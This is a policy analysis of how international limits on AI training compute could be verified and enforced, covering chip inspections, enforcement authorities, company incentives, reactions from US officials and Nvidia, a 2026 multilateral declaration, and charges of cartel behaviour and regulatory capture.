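Governments will use AI for military and intelligence work, and they will not want a rival's inspectors nearby. Harack and colleagues advise states to keep AI chips away from other sensitive equipment so that inspections reveal less. For the most secret work, they suggest studying sealed, movable containers that hold chips and monitoring equipment and could be kept at undisclosed locations. Cryptographic commitments would protect the data.

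The main weakness of this answer is that it depends on hardware that both sides trust. Nvidia did not design the security features of its Hopper chips, which include the H100, to resist sophisticated physical attacks, and a government with the chips in its own building could attempt such attacks. Recorders on network cables are more promising because engineers can build them from simpler, older kinds of chip that both governments can examine.

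The draft treaty would give inspectors much more access. They could read the code and data for every run above 10²² FLOP, but could not take copies away. Checks would be lighter at sensitive sites, which would make the treaty easier for armed forces to accept but might seem unfair to everyone else.

#### Strict checks would require too much surveillance

OpenAI's 2023 post raised the concern that a complete halt would require global surveillance, and the arithmetic supports it. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, what takes 16 H100s today will take only one H100 in about two and a half years. Powerful gaming graphics cards can already do some of the same work. Scher and colleagues accept that ordinary computers would eventually become dangerous at this rate, and they consider monitoring those computers morally undesirable.

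Scher and colleagues propose stopping the research that makes training more efficient. Governments would track where people with relevant skills work, interview them, and place auditors in some organisations. The paper puts the number of researchers at leading AI companies at around 5,000, far fewer than the number of computer owners. Scher and colleagues argue that the alternative is worse, because a company that built a controllable superintelligence could give a handful of people unprecedented power.

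That reply is persuasive only to someone who already thinks superintelligence is close and extremely dangerous. A ban on research would also be harder to verify than a limit on chips, because a few people with ordinary computers can work on a new algorithm.

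## Who would enforce the rules, and against whom

If an inspector finds a forbidden training run, someone still needs the power to stop it. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei have between them suggested four kinds of authority: an international agency, an American standards body that other countries join, a coalition of democracies that controls the supply of chips, and a voluntary agreement among companies. Any of these could face a developer that defies the rules of the country it works in, or a government that stays out and lets its developers carry on.

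Control of compute could help against both, but how quickly depends on how the authority uses it. Shutting down chips that a developer already has works at once, though the authority needs access to the building or a remote switch in the chips. Refusing to sell new chips is easier but takes years to have much effect. If a country loses its supply, a tenth of its chips fail each year, and everyone else doubles their stock annually, then after two years its stock relative to everyone else's will be about a fifth of what it was. That might deter a government from cheating, but it would not interrupt a 29-day training run already under way.

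### Four kinds of authority

| Authority | Power over a developer that refuses | Power over a state that stays out | What control of compute would add |
|---|---|---|---|
| International agency | Only through the developer's own government | None, unless the Security Council or a group of states acts | Inspection as a condition of buying chips, if exporting countries agree |
| US-led standards body | Exclusion from the American market, once its tests are compulsory | Little, beyond the loss of American customers | Chips and cloud services only for developers that take part |
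| Coalition of democracies | Each member's own laws | Loss of chips and chipmaking equipment | Most of its power over outsiders |
| Voluntary agreement | None | None | A threat that companies renting chips to rivals could make |

Nuclear trade rules offer a precedent for the international agency. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, members may not supply nuclear material, or equipment for processing it, to a state without nuclear weapons unless IAEA safeguards apply. A similar rule for AI would require a country to admit inspectors before buying advanced chips. The agency would have no chips of its own to withhold, so the rule would depend on exporters' willingness to lose sales. It would be hard to use against the United States, whose companies design most of the chips, and would become less effective against China as Chinese chip factories improved.

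An American body would have a powerful government behind it if Congress gave it legal authority. In June 2026, the US government froze access to Anthropic's best models overnight without restricting the company's chips. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, relays a *Financial Times* report that the episode helped prompt a British government review of the effects of losing access to American models. A threat to switch off a model could influence an ally much faster than a threat to withhold next year's chips, but it would not work on a country with good models of its own.

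Amodei's coalition relies on compute more than the other proposals do. He wants membership to become increasingly attractive compared with staying outside, until ideally the whole world joins. The pressure to join would be greatest on countries that cannot make chips. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment observed that advanced economies other than the United States and China get much of their compute through supply chains that those two countries control (Fortune, 2026). Few of these economies have a frontier developer, so the coalition would have the most power over the states least likely to build a dangerous model. It would also struggle to discipline its leading member, because the others could hardly cut off the country that designs their chips.

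A voluntary agreement among five or six American companies could cover most of the industry from its first day. Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, estimates that these companies control 80–90% of frontier training compute, though the figure is rough. But if a tenth of the world's roughly 20 million frontier AI chips were outside the agreement, that would be 2 million chips. If they performed like H100s, 20,000 of them could complete a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP in about two weeks.

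Some companies have power over their competitors because they rent chips to them. ProMarket, a publication on competition policy, questions whether SpaceX's recent deal to supply Anthropic with compute could reduce competition between the two. In theory, SpaceX could threaten to cut Anthropic off for breaking a safety agreement. It could also make that threat in a commercial dispute, and Anthropic would have no equivalent threat in return.

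### Why the companies leave enforcement open

One innocent explanation for the gaps in the lab leaders' proposals is that companies cannot sign treaties, fine one another or close a foreign data centre, so they have to leave those powers to governments. Altman wrote in September, "Where we will need the help of our government is for international coordination", according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). It also makes sense to agree on what to measure before setting penalties, because a regulator that relies on a poor test will fine some of the wrong companies.

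Waiting could mean that binding rules arrive too late, however. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* criticised the approach Amodei favoured before June 2026, which was to pass transparency laws first and binding rules later. Almost three years passed between the release of ChatGPT and California's SB 53, a fairly light law, while Amodei expected powerful AI within one or two years. An international enforcement system would probably take longer to negotiate than a state law.

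A more sceptical explanation is that the companies are among the largest buyers of compute and do not want anyone to restrict it. Longterm Wiki puts the combined 2026 capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and xAI at more than $700 billion. If a company buys a $30 billion cluster and expects it to last five years, the cluster loses $500 million in value every month, so a rule that left a third of it idle would waste about $170 million a month. The month of agent testing in the earlier example would cost about $450,000. A company could sincerely support the tests and still have a strong financial reason not to suggest a cap on its chips.

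Amodei's record counts against the most cynical version of this explanation. The framework Anthropic published with his June essay calls for "regulatory authority with teeth", including the power to block Anthropic's own models. The embedded evaluators he proposes could also read the company's computing records. Both he and Altman support restricting China's chips, but neither has asked for an outside authority that could cap or shut off an American company's chips. Commercial interest may explain the difference, as may a sincere belief that an authoritarian government with powerful AI is the greater danger.

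### How Washington and Nvidia responded

The American government could do the most to enforce any of these plans, but its president has rejected the case for them. On 14 September, two days after Amodei called for a slowdown, Donald Trump wrote that AI taking over the world was a "HOAX". He said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and that limits on the technology would please China. He also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them.

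ABC News reports that Trump took credit for already stopping Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things. The June freeze partly supports that claim. But a power that depends on one person's judgement is a poor basis for an agreement, because companies cannot predict what will trigger it and foreign governments cannot rely on it.

Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, took a call from Trump on stage that day, and the two agreed that there was too much alarm about AI. Huang called the warnings "irresponsible" and said that the idea of AI destroying humanity was "not grounded on science", according to The Straits Times. His company has a lot to lose from a slowdown. Stocks slipped that morning as investors considered a possible fall in demand for chips, and ProMarket points out that Nvidia has also invested in OpenAI and xAI, two of its customers. Huang could still be right about the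 risk. His opposition matters because an agency that tracked chips would want Nvidia's sales records, and an agency that shut chips off remotely would need Nvidia's engineers.

David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, attacked Amodei's plan in August as "a DMV for AI", after the Department of Motor Vehicles, which issues driving licences in many American states and is known for long waits. He predicted that models would be held up awaiting approval and that the plan would handicap America against China, which would not adopt the same constraints.

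The length of the queue would depend on staffing and on how many models the rules covered. A critique of OpenAI's June blueprint, hosted on the Institute for Security and Technology's website, counts roughly five frontier labs and suggests that government assessors could be faster than a new private industry. If each lab released four models a year and each test occupied one team for 30 days, the agency would have 600 days of testing a year, which two teams could handle. If a low compute threshold meant that the rules covered 50 developers releasing models at the same rate, the agency would need at least 17 teams.

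Kahn answers the point about China by noting that its laws on data labelling and AI-generated content are already stricter than American ones. These laws show that the Chinese government is willing to regulate AI, but they do not slow down training, so Sacks's worry remains.

Two weeks after his posts, Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The vice president welcomed it as a way of working with companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

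None of the commitments in these accounts concerns chips or training compute. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) reports that Trump wanted more data centres. Amodei thought the accord encouraged steps similar to his embedded evaluators, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make it binding. If the accord became binding, the government could punish a company that refused an audit, which no private standards body can do.

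### What other governments want

China has objected to American leadership more than to oversight itself. After June discussions of a US-led coalition, China called for a global AI organisation open to all countries, ITPro reported. The two governments have made some progress directly with each other. When Trump hosted a Chinese state visit in September, the White House announced a hotline for AI incidents and encouraged further cooperation.

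The prime minister of Norway and the president of Finland tried to organise countries other than the United States and China. On 21 September, leaders from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), a declaration published on the Finnish president's website. It asks companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. It also asks governments to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, help with verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". By 25 September, 26 countries had signed, but the United States and China had not, according to Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026).

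The declaration does not mention compute, chips or data centres. Its proposed institution would decide when governments should meet based on what models can do, but the declaration does not say it could make anyone attend. The Netherlands, which signed the declaration, has considerable influence over the supply of compute because its government controls exports of ASML's lithography machines. It could try to make those exports conditional on inspections, but it would risk a serious dispute with Washington and damage to ASML, its most valuable technology company.

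Britain was not among the first signatories. It has sought a compact through the G20, a group of major economies, which would at least put the two indispensable governments, the United States and China, in the same negotiation. But the G20 has no inspectors and its declarations are not legally binding, so its members would have to create any means of enforcement separately.

### The cartel charge

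Aidan Gomez, the head of Cohere, fears that the enforcers will be the leading companies. In Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, published the day after Amodei's call for a slowdown, Gomez accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to a few dominant companies writing the world's safety standards while also deciding how fast the technology develops. He calls this a "cartel" and accuses the companies of using fear to get competition rules relaxed.

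Gomez gives two precedents. In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission designated three credit-rating firms whose ratings would count under its capital rules, and it never published criteria for others to join them. The companies that issued the bonds paid for the ratings. Twenty-five years later there were still only three designated firms, and they later gave top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the financial crisis. In 1985 European carmakers won an exemption from competition law after arguing that safety required them to control who sold and serviced their cars.

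The credit-rating case is a good warning about auditors. If the companies' planned standards authority certified only a few auditors and let developers pay them, it would recreate both problems. Published criteria would make it easier for new auditors to enter, and the levy suggested earlier for embedded evaluators could also fund audits. The precedent is less useful for judging a slowdown because the rating firms did not hold back a product they thought was dangerous.

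Gomez has commercial interests of his own. Cohere sells AI to banks, telecommunications companies and defence ministries, and in Gomez (2026), *Cohere CEO on G7 leaders’ choice*, he told governments that they faced a choice between "sovereign AI" and "digital serfdom". Governments have more reason to buy from Cohere if they distrust American laboratories. But who writes the rules would matter just as much if he had nothing to sell.

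Competition law offers a way to distinguish harmless cooperation among the companies from suspicious cooperation. In comments to American antitrust agencies, the Mercatus Center argued that the main question is whether a collaboration is likely to hurt consumers by restricting output, coordinating prices, excluding rivals or suppressing innovation. A shared test for biological risks does none of these things if any developer can use it. A private agreement to train smaller models deliberately restricts output and delays innovation, so its defenders would have to show that the harm it prevents outweighs those losses.

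Companies may be too cautious to cooperate even where it would help. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that the threat of antitrust action can deter companies from testing jointly, sharing safety information and pooling resources. A law requiring every frontier developer to slow down would avoid much of this problem, because the companies would be following a public rule instead of making a private agreement. It would also let Gomez and other competitors argue about the terms in Congress.

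Monitoring compute could itself raise a competition problem. To check that nobody was cheating on a slowdown, the companies would need records of how many chips each was using and for what. A cartel could use the same records to see which member was expanding. An independent body would therefore have to collect the data and tell the companies only whether each had kept its promise.

### Regulatory capture and the small developer

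Sacks makes a slightly different complaint about Amodei, accusing Anthropic of regulatory capture, or getting the government to write rules that suit it. In his view, Anthropic exaggerates the risks of AI to win strict laws that it can afford to follow but its smaller rivals cannot. The Michael Dukakis Institute's *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis Calls for a U.S.- Led Global AI Watchdog* raised a milder version of this concern about Hassabis's plan, warning that the new body's legitimacy would depend on protection from corporate capture and political manipulation.

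Amodei replied that Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies with low revenue or training spending, or apply only to the most capable models. Altman has said that standards should not lock in incumbents, and Hassabis would exempt start-ups and universities whose models are behind the frontier. These exemptions address the claim that the rules would crush every small company, but they do less for a fairly small company that wants to reach the frontier, the kind of competitor incumbents have most reason to fear.

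A compute threshold spares most small developers, but those just above it can face a heavy burden because much of the cost of compliance is the same for any company. If audits and paperwork cost $2 million a year, they would add about 5% to the $39 million price of a 10²⁵ FLOP run, but only 0.2% to a $1 billion training budget. The threshold also applies to smaller companies as compute gets cheaper. If the price of compute fell by 30% a year, the $39 million run would cost about $13 million after three years.

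Legislators have tried to exempt smaller companies by adding a minimum revenue, such as the $500 million in SB 53. Lawfare notes that start-ups dispute whether such exemptions spare them extra work. One possible reason is that large customers may ask every supplier for documents that the law requires only from the biggest. A revenue test would also miss a laboratory that had raised several billion dollars from investors and sold nothing, but a threshold based on training spending would catch it.

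Amodei and Sacks both worry about concentration of power, but they disagree about where it comes from. Amodei told his critics that AI naturally concentrates economic power because training and serving powerful models takes so much compute. He argued that open models are only a partial remedy, since people still need chips to run them. Sacks replied that frontier AI was "too powerful to centralize". If Amodei is right, the market would favour a few large companies even without regulation, and an authority that controlled the supply of chips could reduce the imbalance or worsen it.

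The effect on competition would depend on how the oversight body limited compute. Suppose the leading company's largest training run uses 10²⁶ FLOP and a newcomer's uses 10²⁴. If a rule lets every developer double its largest run each year, and both do so, the newcomer's will still be a hundredth the size of the leader's after ten years. A fixed ceiling of 10²⁶ FLOP would stop the leader's runs from growing and let the newcomer catch up, provided it could buy the chips. ProMarket warns that Nvidia has an incentive to serve companies it has invested in before their competitors. An authority that rationed chips would have to prevent such favouritism, and it would face lobbying from the companies that already had the most chips.
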